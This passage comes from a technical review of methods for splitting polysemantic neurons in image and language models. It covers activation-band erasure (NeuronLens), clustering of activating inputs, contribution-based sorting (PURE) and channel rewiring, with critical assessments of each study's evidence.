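A single cut-off halfway between the means would separate the concepts better than these wide bands. In the example, a cut-off at 1.5 puts 84% of each concept's activations on the correct side. NeuronLens uses wide bands because it is designed to erase concepts, and a narrow band would miss many of a concept's activations. On AG-News, GPT-2's accuracy on the erased class fell from 0.90 with τ = 0.3 to 0.73 with τ = 1.2 and 0.61 with τ = 2.4. Widening the band further, to τ = 4.5, barely changed accuracy on the erased class but lowered accuracy on the other classes from 0.93 to 0.88.

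Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but it varied widely when they compared the activations for every pair of classes. In BERT, an older text model from Google, 86% of the comparisons on a dataset of encyclopedia entries showed an overlap of less than a quarter. In Llama, on texts labelled with six emotions, only 4% of the comparisons showed an overlap that small, and 76% showed an overlap of more than half. They acknowledge that the overlap prevents NeuronLens from separating concepts completely.

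Their examples also look more like a gradual scale than a set of separate bands. For one Llama coordinate, Sci/Tech articles near the middle of the band are about microprocessors. Those near the top, such as one on Wi-Fi subscription plans, mix technology with business. Those near the bottom include one about genetically altered mice that became "marathon racers". A language model picked out these themes, but it was given the class labels and which part of the band each article came from, so its judgement was not independent.

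### Erasing a concept

The main evidence for NeuronLens comes from experiments that erase one class at a time near the end of the network. If the bands isolate a concept, accuracy should fall sharply on the erased class and change little on the others. Haider and colleagues masked 30% of the neurons in Llama and 50% in BERT and GPT-2, choosing those with the largest average activation for the class, ignoring sign. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, where 1 means that every answer is correct. DBPedia is the dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

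| Model and dataset | Erased class, whole neurons | Erased class, bands only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, bands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −0.271 | −0.261 | +0.012 | +0.013 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −0.871 | −0.849 | −0.155 | −0.063 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −0.810 | −0.782 | −0.154 | −0.015 |
| Llama, AG-News | −0.934 | −0.935 | −0.660 | −0.484 |
| Llama, Emotions | −0.795 | −0.797 | −0.696 | −0.594 |
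| Llama, DBPedia | −0.992 | −0.986 | −0.912 | −0.663 |

Both kinds of masking damage the erased class about equally, as expected, because the band contains nearly all of that class's activations. Masking only the band does less damage to the other classes. The difference is clearest for GPT-2 on DBPedia, where the loss in accuracy on other classes falls from 0.154 to 0.015. With Llama on AG-News the loss is still 0.484, so the model misclassifies almost half of the other articles, all of which it had classified correctly before.

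These results show that activation strength carries some information about the class, but not that any particular neuron has separate bands, because the experiments mask hundreds of neurons together. Even if each neuron's activation differed only slightly between classes, masking by band would leave more of the network's activity intact on other inputs than masking whole neurons would.

Masking by band also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. Erasing an AG-News class this way raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 8.0, while masking whole neurons raised it to 12.8. Part of this difference may arise because the bands come from activations at one position, where the model is about to name an article's class, and activations elsewhere in ordinary text may often fall outside them.

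A gentler version of the method multiplies each activation in the band by a factor that rises from 0 at the mean to 0.5 at the edges, instead of setting them all to zero. On DBPedia, Llama's accuracy on the non-target categories then fell by 0.11 to 0.31, depending on the target, compared with 0.49 to 0.85 for zeroing. However, the erasure was less complete. For two of the 14 categories, accuracy on the target fell by less than 0.25.

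Haider and colleagues also tested concepts narrower than news topics and emotions, including pronouns, brackets and punctuation marks. When they erased the concept of question marks in Llama, accuracy on question marks fell by 0.94 with whole neurons and 0.89 with bands. Accuracy on full stops and exclamation marks fell by 0.23 with whole neurons and 0.09 with bands. Bands therefore help with narrow concepts too, although each of these tests used only 100 examples. In a preliminary experiment, bands also reduced side effects when applied to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which suggests that even these units can mean different things when they fire at different strengths.

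The method works much better in late layers. When Haider and colleagues masked by band to erase an emotion in the third of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy on the other emotions fell by 0.51 to 0.61. In the last layer, the drop was about 0.01 or less for five of the six emotions and 0.27 for the sixth. Activations for different classes overlapped heavily in early layers and started to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Some separation near the output is unsurprising, because they had fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict these same labels.

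### Overlap in the first layers

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, found very little separation. They studied neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. These are neurons in the ordinary sense, with a nonlinear function, unlike the coordinates in NeuronLens. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation and sorted them into five categories of meaning, once by clustering the tokens' embeddings and once by asking a GPT-4 model to group them.

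Average activation differed significantly between the categories in only 18 to 31% of the neurons analysed, depending on the layer and the sorting method. Chance would produce about 5%, so the relationship is real but uncommon. The range between a category's weakest and strongest activation contained, on average, 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the category itself. If a neuron had five categories of 20 tokens, and each category spanned the neuron's full activation range, the ratio would be 5, so the overlap is close to complete. This is a strict test, because one token with unusually weak activation and one with unusually strong activation are enough to stretch a category across the whole range.

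Pichat and colleagues also divided each neuron's 100 tokens into quarters by activation. In the first layer, the average similarity between tokens rose from 0.35 in the weakest quarter to 0.39 in the strongest. Tokens with very high activations are therefore slightly more alike, but across most of the range, activation does not separate tokens by meaning.

These findings conflict less with NeuronLens than they seem to. Haider and colleagues also found heavy overlap in early layers, the only ones Pichat and colleagues examined. The 100 strongest tokens cover only the top of a neuron's range, so comparing them would miss a neuron with one meaning at high activations and another at low ones. Together, the two studies suggest that activation strength can reflect broad classes near the output but reveals little about the meanings of individual tokens near the input.

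*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat et al., 2025) offers an explanation. A moderately strong activation can come from any one of several earlier neurons, so two tokens with the same activation may have nothing in common. The toy neuron's activation of 3 is ambiguous in this way. A very strong activation usually requires several earlier neurons to respond to the same token, and the few tokens that meet this condition tend to be similar. But a very strong activation can still have more than one meaning, as when a patch containing both a dog and a violin gives the toy neuron an activation of 6.

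### Finding ranges before naming them

An older approach for image classifiers first divides up a neuron's activations and then looks for concepts. It builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which describes a neuron with a logical formula that joins labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas take the strongest 0.5% of the neuron's activations, mark the image regions these come from, and search for a formula that covers the same regions. A formula's score is the area that it and the neuron both cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

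Longer formulas can correct a misleading label. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05, but a formula with ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Other neurons only seemed to do so because the dataset had no label for what they detect. For example, one neuron matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it detects vertical rails.

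A formula with OR lists a neuron's meanings but does not indicate which one is present. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco try to infer this from how strongly the neuron fires. They use k-means to divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then search for a three-concept formula for each range. The ranges therefore come from the neuron's own activations, although the concept names still come from a labelled dataset. They chose five ranges because using more mostly repeated the same labels.

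Some neurons have different meanings in different activation ranges. One in the image classifier ResNet-18, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. Other neurons have one meaning that becomes more specific as activation rises, such as one that responds to streets throughout its upper ranges, but in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialization. They found that weaker activations often correspond to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and tend to fall on the area around the object that triggers the strongest ones. Dividing such a neuron into ranges gives different levels of detail, which may not be different meanings.

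La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the neurons they inspected responded to unrelated concepts when they considered all five ranges, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. The figure was 31% for the strongest activations alone, and some of the difference may come from weak activations that have no clear concept. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". The search gave the same kind of formula for untrained networks, so it returns such formulas when activations are random.

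These default formulas also show that a good score can be misleading. The lowest range scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.09 for the highest, because common colours cover large parts of most images. Without the comparison to untrained networks, the weakest activations would seem to have the clearest meanings. An activation without a clear label can still affect the network's output, as Oikarinen and Weng's ablations showed.

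### Positive and negative activations

La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative. In that layer, 95% of neurons received default formulas in the middle range around zero, but only 5% did in the most negative range and 5% in the most positive. Strongly negative activations can therefore have specific meanings too, which makes zero a natural place to divide a neuron. The positive and negative sides cannot overlap, and they push the next layer in opposite directions because the same outgoing weight multiplies both.

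Many language models replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and Swish, which turn negative pre-activations into small negative outputs instead of zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tests whether models use this negative side, focusing on Wasserstein neurons, a small group whose pre-activations have a distribution far from normal. It reports that removing only the negative pre-activations of these neurons harmed the models' grammar. A control ablation that raised perplexity by the same amount left grammar largely intact but did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar. The negative side therefore has a specific role in grammar. For the two signs to count as separate meanings, the positive side would also have to do something different.

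Many recent language models use gated neurons, which are harder to divide by sign. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, called the gate and the input, and its activation is Swish(gate) × input. When the input is 1, gates of 2, −1 and −5 give activations of 1.76, −0.27 and −0.03. A slightly negative gate therefore reverses the neuron's effect, while a strongly negative one almost switches it off.

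*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate measures whether the next word is likely to be a verb. When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens an existing prediction of the word "review". When the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron weakens that prediction of "review".

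The gate and the input can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for examining these combinations and reports that some neurons have quite different functions in different ones. The sign of the activation cannot fully separate these functions, because it is positive whenever the gate and the input have the same sign. Researchers therefore have to record the gate and the input separately.

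## Splitting a neuron by the inputs that excite it

Many methods start from a neuron's inputs because its activation alone does not identify what excited it. The toy neuron, for example, can have an activation of 3 for a picture of either a dog or a violin. A researcher runs a large dataset through the network, keeps the inputs that excite the neuron most, represents each one as a vector, and groups similar vectors with a clustering algorithm. Each cluster is treated as one meaning, which a person or a language model names by looking at the inputs in it.

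Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used an early version of this method to improve synthetic pictures of what excites a neuron. A neuron for grocery stores has to respond to both rows of fruit and shopfronts, and a single synthetic picture tended to jumble the two. For each of the roughly 1,300 training images of grocery stores, they recorded the activations of 4,096 neurons in a late layer. They compressed these vectors to two dimensions and grouped them into ten clusters with k-means. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and used the result as the starting point for a separate synthetic picture. The final pictures included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop seen from the car park.

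Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of clusters in advance, so those ten clusters are not ten meanings. They also got ten clusters for a bell pepper neuron, including one of green peppers on the plant and another of green peppers on a cutting board.

### Apples and sports in one neuron

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, applied this method to polysemantic neurons and used a distance threshold to set the number of clusters. They studied a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, which has 2,048 channels, using 130 images from each of 1,000 classes. They averaged each channel's activations over the whole image to get a vector of 2,048 numbers per image. For each neuron, they kept the 100 images that excited it most.

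They first used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. They chose each merger to add as little as possible to the variance within clusters, a rule known as Ward linkage, and stopped when the next merger would exceed the threshold, which they set at 15. They then ran k-means with the resulting number of clusters, removed images that fitted their cluster poorly, and dropped any cluster with fewer than five images. The average of a cluster's remaining vectors, scaled to length 1, gives a direction in the layer's activation space. To measure how well a new image matches this direction, one multiplies each of its 2,048 activations by the direction's corresponding entry and adds up the products.

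Neuron 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes, and to three images dominated by a net-like pattern. At a threshold of 15, these formed three clusters, and the rule about small clusters then removed the nets. Only 52 of the 100 images remained at the end, so "apples and sports" describes about half of the neuron's strongest inputs. Other neurons responded to both peacocks and vans, or to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

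Neuron 1 responded to underwater images. At thresholds between about 14 and 17, it had two clusters, one of general underwater scenes, such as coral, and one of scuba divers. Above 17, the two merged. O'Mahony and colleagues treat the threshold as the user's choice of how finely to divide a neuron. Unlike the number of clusters, the threshold at which two clusters merge also suggests how similar they are. Apples and sports stayed separate up to about 28, which fits the impression that they have less in common than coral and divers.

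However, under Ward linkage this merging point also depends on cluster size. For the same distance between cluster averages, two clusters of 50 images merge at a value almost three times as high as a cluster of three and a cluster of 97 do. A rare meaning is therefore more likely to be merged into a common one before the clustering stops.

A cluster's average can also be a poor detector of the cluster's meaning. In the earlier two-neuron example, dogs gave activations of (3, 2) and violins gave (3, 0). The violin average points along (1, 0), which is the toy neuron itself, so dogs and violins both score 3 on it. In a layer with 2,048 channels, other channels will usually help distinguish such clusters. O'Mahony and colleagues checked this for neuron 35 and found that the images scoring highest on its two directions separated cleanly into apples and sports. Synthetic pictures for the sports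 direction mostly showed large green areas like playing fields, so "sports" may be too broad a name.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, also judged directions from the layer's first eight neurons. In four questions, they had to spot the intruder among images that scored highly on one direction, and every answer was right. In another four, they were asked whether a given label fitted a set of images, and 97% of the answers were yes. The only objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". This is good evidence that the images scoring highest on a direction share a recognisable theme, though the test was small and included no images with lower scores.

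### Content that the neuron ignores

O'Mahony and colleagues' vectors describe everything the layer detects in an image, including things that have no effect on the neuron. Suppose the toy neuron's layer receives two more inputs, for grass and sky, and the neuron's weights for both are zero. A dog on grass gives (2, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0), a dog against the sky gives (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 3), and a violin on grass gives (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0). The two dog pictures have a cosine similarity of 5/14, or 0.36, while the two pictures on grass have a similarity of 9/14, or 0.64, so clustering these vectors would group the pictures by background. Dreyer and colleagues found this problem in a real neuron for vegetation on the horizon, where unrelated aeroplanes and boats distorted the distances between images.

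In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Alex Foote reduces this problem by multiplying each entry of the neuron's input vector **h** by the neuron's weight for that entry:

**e** = **h** ⊙ **w**,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Adding up the entries of **e**, along with any bias, gives the neuron's pre-activation. In the example, grass and sky drop out because their weights are zero. The two dogs then have a similarity of 1, and the dog and the violin have a similarity of 0.

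Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 texts from the web. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 texts on which its activation reached at least 75% of its known maximum. He took the first 100 that qualified instead of the strongest 100, so that the sample would include activations below the maximum. He took each text's vector from the token on which the neuron fired most strongly, then grouped the vectors by cosine distance using hierarchical clustering.

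One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a common meaning and a rare one, and the common one had almost 50 times as many examples. Someone reading the texts in order could easily have stopped before reaching the rare meaning.

The weighting made the clusters more compact and moved them farther apart. Across all neurons, the median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 with plain input vectors to 0.21 with weighted ones, while the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. These distances were measured with the same kind of vector used to form the clusters, so they do not prove that the weighted clusters match meanings better. Foote's evidence for that is his impression that the weighted clusters contained fewer errors.

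For language models in particular, the clusters could also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The neuron's inputs come from the residual stream, where no set of axes is special, and rotating the axes would change the entry-by-entry products without changing the neuron's activation. Foote notes that the method also misses features that only several neurons together reveal, because it examines one neuron at a time, and that it uses only one token from each text.

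### Several descriptions for one neuron

Automatic methods for describing language-model neurons have usually given each neuron a single description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each neuron five, one for each cluster of text that activates it. They collect 1,000 excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long, from the top 1% of the neuron's activations. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. From each cluster, they take the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most, mark the most activating words, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what the excerpts have in common.

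An earlier method had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but Kopf and colleagues' descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, nearly all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time. The number of clusters is always five, so it doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the descriptions are and treat high similarity as a sign of a single meaning.

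The test of a description compares the neuron's activations on generated texts that fit the description with its activations on control texts. The score is the proportion of pairs, each with one matching text and one control, in which the matching text excites the neuron more, so chance is 0.5. The test was also repeated with descriptions of randomly grouped sentences and with descriptions taken from other neurons.

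| Source of the five descriptions (GPT-2 XL) | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The older method, which gives each neuron a single description, scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues emphasise that the best of their five descriptions scored 0.85, but picking the best of five after testing raises any method's score. Descriptions of other neurons, used as a random baseline, reach 0.65 when picked this way. Comparing 0.85 with that baseline is fairer, and it shows that at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something real. The five descriptions average 0.65, about the same as the older method's score.

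In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 0.52, so a typical description barely predicted what excited the neuron. Many of the descriptions were probably wrong or too vague. Dividing one meaning too finely would not explain such a low score, because texts about part of a concept should still excite the neuron.

One possible cause is the outside model that produces the vectors. It represents a whole excerpt, while the neuron may respond to a single word. If a neuron fired on commas, the excerpts could form clusters for recipes, court cases and sports reports, and none of those topics would explain why it fired. The outside model can also separate senses of a word that the network does not distinguish. If a neuron responded to the spelling "bank", for example, the outside model would separate excerpts about rivers from excerpts about money.

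### Clustering explanations instead of inputs

*NeuronScope* clusters at a later stage. GPT-4o first reads the texts that most excite a neuron and writes several broad explanations, then splits the explanations into sentences that each state one condition, in the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model converts the sentences into vectors, HDBSCAN groups them, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a provisional meaning.

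A revision stage then gives each meaning a simulation score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out texts. GPT-4o receives the earlier explanations with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the stage keeps the best one. This repeats up to five times.

The study covered 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Revision raised the average correlation in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66. The procedure picks the best of up to 40 candidates by the same kind of score, so some of this gain may come from selection. The only numerical comparison is with the same method without revision, so the results do not show that splitting explanations works better than writing a single one.

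The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B but only 2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts include overlapping descriptions. For one Llama neuron, the three meanings were the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each later meaning includes the one before it, so they look more like three descriptions of one meaning than three separate meanings.

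Errors can remain through the whole process, as they did for another Llama neuron. GPT-4o first gave three explanations, about calculation, the beginnings of comments or lines of code, and faulty code. Splitting gave 16 sentences, and clustering reduced them to six. None of the six mentioned calculation, and two described comments in code. Another referred to empty or oddly placed double curly braces, and still did after revision. These braces are probably the marks the researchers put around activating words in GPT-4o's prompt, in which case the explanation describes the prompt and not the neuron.

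### Which inputs to keep

The methods differ at every step, so when they find different numbers of meanings, the reason may be the method as much as the network.

| Method | Inputs kept for a neuron | What the vectors represent | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Top 1,000 of 50,000 images, for neurons inside the network | The image's activations in the layer | Fixed at ten |
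| O'Mahony and colleagues | Top 100 of 130,000 images | The image's activations in the layer | Set by a distance threshold |
| *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* | Up to 100 texts above 75% of maximum activation | The neuron's inputs times its weights | Set by a distance threshold |
| Kopf and colleagues | 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% | The excerpt, according to an outside model | Fixed at five |
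| *NeuronScope* | The most strongly activating texts | Sentences that explain the neuron, according to an outside model | Inferred by HDBSCAN |

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score how polysemantic each channel of ResNet-50 is. They cluster the 50 image patches that most excite the channel, using vectors from CLIP, and combine three measures of the clusters into the score. They also tested how much the number of patches matters. The ranking of channels based on 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the ranking based on 50. With ten patches, the correlation was 0.21.

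Part of this instability may come from the score itself. To find out how well random data would cluster, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it can't remove clusters. In a simpler check that avoids this problem, they measured how distinctly each channel's clusters matched names in a list of concepts, then repeated the measurement with a different text model. The two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.21, so whether a neuron's meanings look distinct depends heavily on the outside model.

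All these methods also leave out inputs that excite the neuron only weakly, so they could miss the dog-like animals in Oikarinen and Weng's snow channel. Foote's 75% rule and Kopf and colleagues' even sampling of the top 1% widen the selection somewhat, but both still draw inputs from near the top of the activation range.

Clustering also cannot find meanings that are absent from the dataset, as O'Mahony et al. and Kopf et al. both acknowledge. This limitation especially affects small samples such as Foote's 10,000 texts.

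### Clustering the whole layer

One way to include weak activations is to cluster a layer's activations on a random sample of inputs, instead of only those that excite a particular neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* did this with HDBSCAN in 2022, before most of the methods above existed. Most of the clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA sequences or emotional states in GPT-2 small. On this view, a polysemantic neuron is active in several regions of the layer's activation space, each with its own meaning.

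The regions have a precise definition in networks with ReLU. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and all inputs with the same pattern of on and off neurons go through the same linear transformation, plus a constant. These inputs occupy a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually treats them similarly.

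The researchers therefore also clustered inputs by their on/off patterns alone, counting how many neurons were on for one input and off for the other. This again produced recognisable groups in GPT-2 small, such as "http" with "https" in an early layer and words for groups of patients in medical trials in a later one. So the on/off pattern carries much of the information about meaning, even without the exact activations.

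However, a coherent cluster does not by itself show that the network uses that cluster as a unit. A network usually gives similar activations to similar inputs, so any small enough region of activation space will tend to contain similar inputs.

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, split each neuron in a language model's layers into 16 simpler ones, one for each cluster of inputs. They sorted the inputs to each layer into clusters with k-means. For each cluster, they copied the layer's weights and set many of the copied weights to zero, choosing which ones so that the copy stayed accurate on that cluster. A new input goes to the copy for its nearest cluster.

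This helped most with Wasserstein neurons, the small group whose pre-activations are far from normally distributed. In one layer of the language model Pythia 1.4B, 98% of these neurons had pre-activations closer to normally distributed within clusters, and the median distance from normal fell by 42%. For all neurons in the layer, the figures were 68% and 19%. The split model also predicted text better than a model with a single copy of the weights reduced to the same degree, although the 16 copies together contain many more weights.

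Sawmya and colleagues call this disentangling neurons, but they aimed to compress models and did not name the clusters or test whether each had one meaning. A distribution closer to normal is weak evidence of a single meaning, as it was for NeuronLens. The 16 clusters are also the same for every neuron in the layer, so a boundary that separates two meanings of one neuron may split a single meaning of another.

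## Splitting a neuron by the earlier units that drive it

Clustering sorts the inputs that excite a neuron but does not divide the neuron itself. To do that, researchers can look at its incoming connections. They assume that different concepts excite a neuron through different units in the previous layer. Dogs, for example, excite the toy neuron through the fur and snout units, and violins excite it through the strings and varnish units. If so, researchers can record which earlier units drove the neuron on each input and use this to identify its meanings and the connections that belong to each one.

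The assumption doesn't always hold. An earlier unit may already mix two concepts, in which case dividing the connections can't separate them. One concept may also arrive through several earlier units and so look like several meanings.

### Contribution vectors

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* clusters texts by a neuron's contribution vector **h** ⊙ **w**, which is each input to the neuron multiplied by its weight. Each entry is the amount that one earlier unit adds to the neuron's pre-activation.

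The toy neuron's contribution vectors are (2, 1, 0, 0) for the dog patch and (0, 0, 1, 2) for the violin patch. Fur and snout contribute only for the dog patch, and strings and varnish only for the violin patch. One can therefore replace the neuron with a dog unit with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and a violin unit with weights (0, 0, 1, 1).

| Image patch | Inputs | Dog unit | Violin unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
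| Dog | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Violin | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and violin | (2, 1, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No particular object | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The sum always equals the original neuron's pre-activation, even for inputs that nobody has tried, because the two lists of weights add up to the original list:

(1, 1, 0, 0) · **h** + (0, 0, 1, 1) · **h** = (1, 1, 1, 1) · **h**,

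where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Such a division is an additive partition of the weights. The split that pairs fur with strings is an additive partition too, so it takes the contribution vectors to choose between them.

### Adding the parts before the nonlinear function

The units' values add up to the neuron's pre-activation, so they have to be summed before the nonlinear function is applied. Suppose the weights for strings and varnish were −1 instead of 1, and a patch gave the inputs (2, 1, 2, 2). The dog unit would give +3 and the violin unit −4, so the original neuron would have a pre-activation of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If each unit had its own ReLU, the dog unit would give 3 and the violin unit 0, and the next layer would receive a total of 3 instead of 0.

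This problem arises only when the parts have opposite signs, but real neurons have many positive and negative weights. Methods that preserve the network's behaviour therefore add up the parts first and apply the nonlinear function once, so the next layer never receives the parts separately. In the example, the neuron passes on nothing about the dog even though the dog unit has a value of 3.

### Sorting inputs by their contributions

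Dreyer and colleagues use contributions to sort a neuron's inputs without changing the network. For a neuron *k*, their method, PURE, gives each earlier unit *i* the same kind of score that Hesse and colleagues use, activation times gradient:

*R*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ/∂*A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ and *A*ₖ are the activations of the two units. For an active ReLU neuron, the gradient is the weight of the connection, so the score equals the earlier unit's contribution. When ReLU sets the neuron to zero, the gradient is zero too and the scores carry no information. This doesn't matter here because PURE uses only the 100 images that excite the neuron most.

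K-means then sorts the 100 lists of scores into clusters, usually two. Each cluster's average represents what Dreyer and colleagues call a virtual neuron. The virtual neuron active on a new image is the one whose average is nearest to that image's scores.

The researchers tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They measured cluster quality by the distances between CLIP embeddings of the image crops, within and between clusters. In all three networks, with anywhere from two to five clusters, PURE's clusters were more distinct than those from O'Mahony and colleagues' method, which clusters the layer's activations. They were almost as distinct as clusters based on DINOv2's embeddings of the crops, which the researchers used as a near-ideal visual sorting. Contributions depend on the neuron's own connections, so they are much less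 affected by irrelevant content, such as the aeroplanes and boats in the pictures of vegetation on the horizon.

Some neurons split into two units with clearly unrelated meanings. One neuron responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Such neurons seem to be a minority in this layer of ResNet-50. When Dreyer and colleagues sorted the CLIP embeddings for each neuron into two clusters, only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons had clusters that were far apart. Some neurons had three meanings, which two clusters couldn't separate properly.

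PURE works poorly when one class dominates the top images. For one neuron, the images that activated it most were mainly of lacewings, a kind of insect. The lacewing images had very similar contributions and formed one cluster, while all the other images were grouped into the second. Another neuron probably detects a triangular shape found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, so the contributions may reflect what this neuron detects more accurately than CLIP does.

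A virtual neuron is only a label for an activation, and each input gets one label. This is awkward when two concepts occur together. The patch with both a dog and a violin has the contribution vector (2, 1, 1, 2), which is equally far from the dog average and the violin average. PURE must assign the patch to one of them, while the dog and violin units with their own weights would each have a value of 3. Researchers also can't generate a synthetic picture for a virtual neuron in the usual way, because the network contains no such unit.

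### Tracing a concept further back

Connections from the previous layer are only the last step of a concept's route through the network. In *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan try to isolate the whole route. They build on work by Hamblin and colleagues, who pruned networks down to the parts that activate a chosen neuron. In the image classifier AlexNet, Anand and colleagues found a unit that responds to dogs and to stripes. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a mask that assigns each weight a number between 0 and 1. The training rewarded masks that kept the unit active on dog images, kept it inactive on other images and switched off as many weights as possible.

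The masks typically kept 3 to 7% of the weights. The unit's activations for dogs and stripes overlapped in the full network but separated in the dog subnetwork. Anand and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the two meanings arise through separate processes. However, they trained the mask to separate dogs from everything else, so its success shows only that some subnetwork can do so. The full network may still compute the two concepts together. The masks also sometimes changed the unit's activations considerably on images outside the training data, and the method doesn't require the subnetworks to add up to the original network.

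### Rewiring a channel for two classes

Hesse and colleagues build the separated units into the network, so researchers can visualise each one or switch it off. They test a channel for polysemanticity on two classes if, in at least 75% of each class's training images, it provides more than 3% of its layer's total contribution to the class score. They call the channel polysemantic if its average contribution vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5.

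They chose the threshold of 0.5 using WordNet, a database that measures how closely word meanings are related. Almost all pairs of classes below this threshold were only distantly related in WordNet. This supports the assumption that different contributions indicate different content, at least in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the only layer they studied.

The method replaces the channel with three new ones. A channel for class 1 starts with all of the original's incoming weights and then drops each connection *i* for which

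ρ × ARVᵢ(class 2) > ARVᵢ(class 1),

where ARVᵢ is the connection's average contribution on images of that class and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, for example, a connection has to contribute more than twice as much for class 2 before the class 1 channel loses it. A channel for class 2 follows the same rule with the classes swapped. The algorithm sets ρ automatically by looking for the value at which each channel responds most strongly to its own class compared with the other.

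Connections that matter about equally for both classes remain in both channels, so summing the two channels' outputs would count them twice. The third channel contains only these shared connections, and the method subtracts its output from that sum.

In the toy neuron with the extra input for brown colouring, that input has a weight of 1 and contributes 2 for both dogs and violins. The dog channel has weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), the violin channel has (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the residual channel has (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). On a brown dog, the three channels give 5, 2 and 2. The combined value is 5 + 2 − 2 = 5, the same as the original pre-activation.

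Hesse and colleagues used the method to split channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. On clock images not used for the split, one of the two resulting channels closely followed the original while the other was mostly inactive, and the reverse was true for cauliflowers. Synthetic pictures of what excites each resulting channel also mixed the two concepts less, though the clock picture still contained faint cauliflower patterns. They suggest that this may be because the two channels still share many connections.

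For every polysemantic channel found in this layer, the table shows the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images | Channel for concept 1 | Channel for concept 2 | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

(The paper's text swaps the two negative figures. The arrangement in its table, used here, comes closer to the required total of 100% for each concept.)

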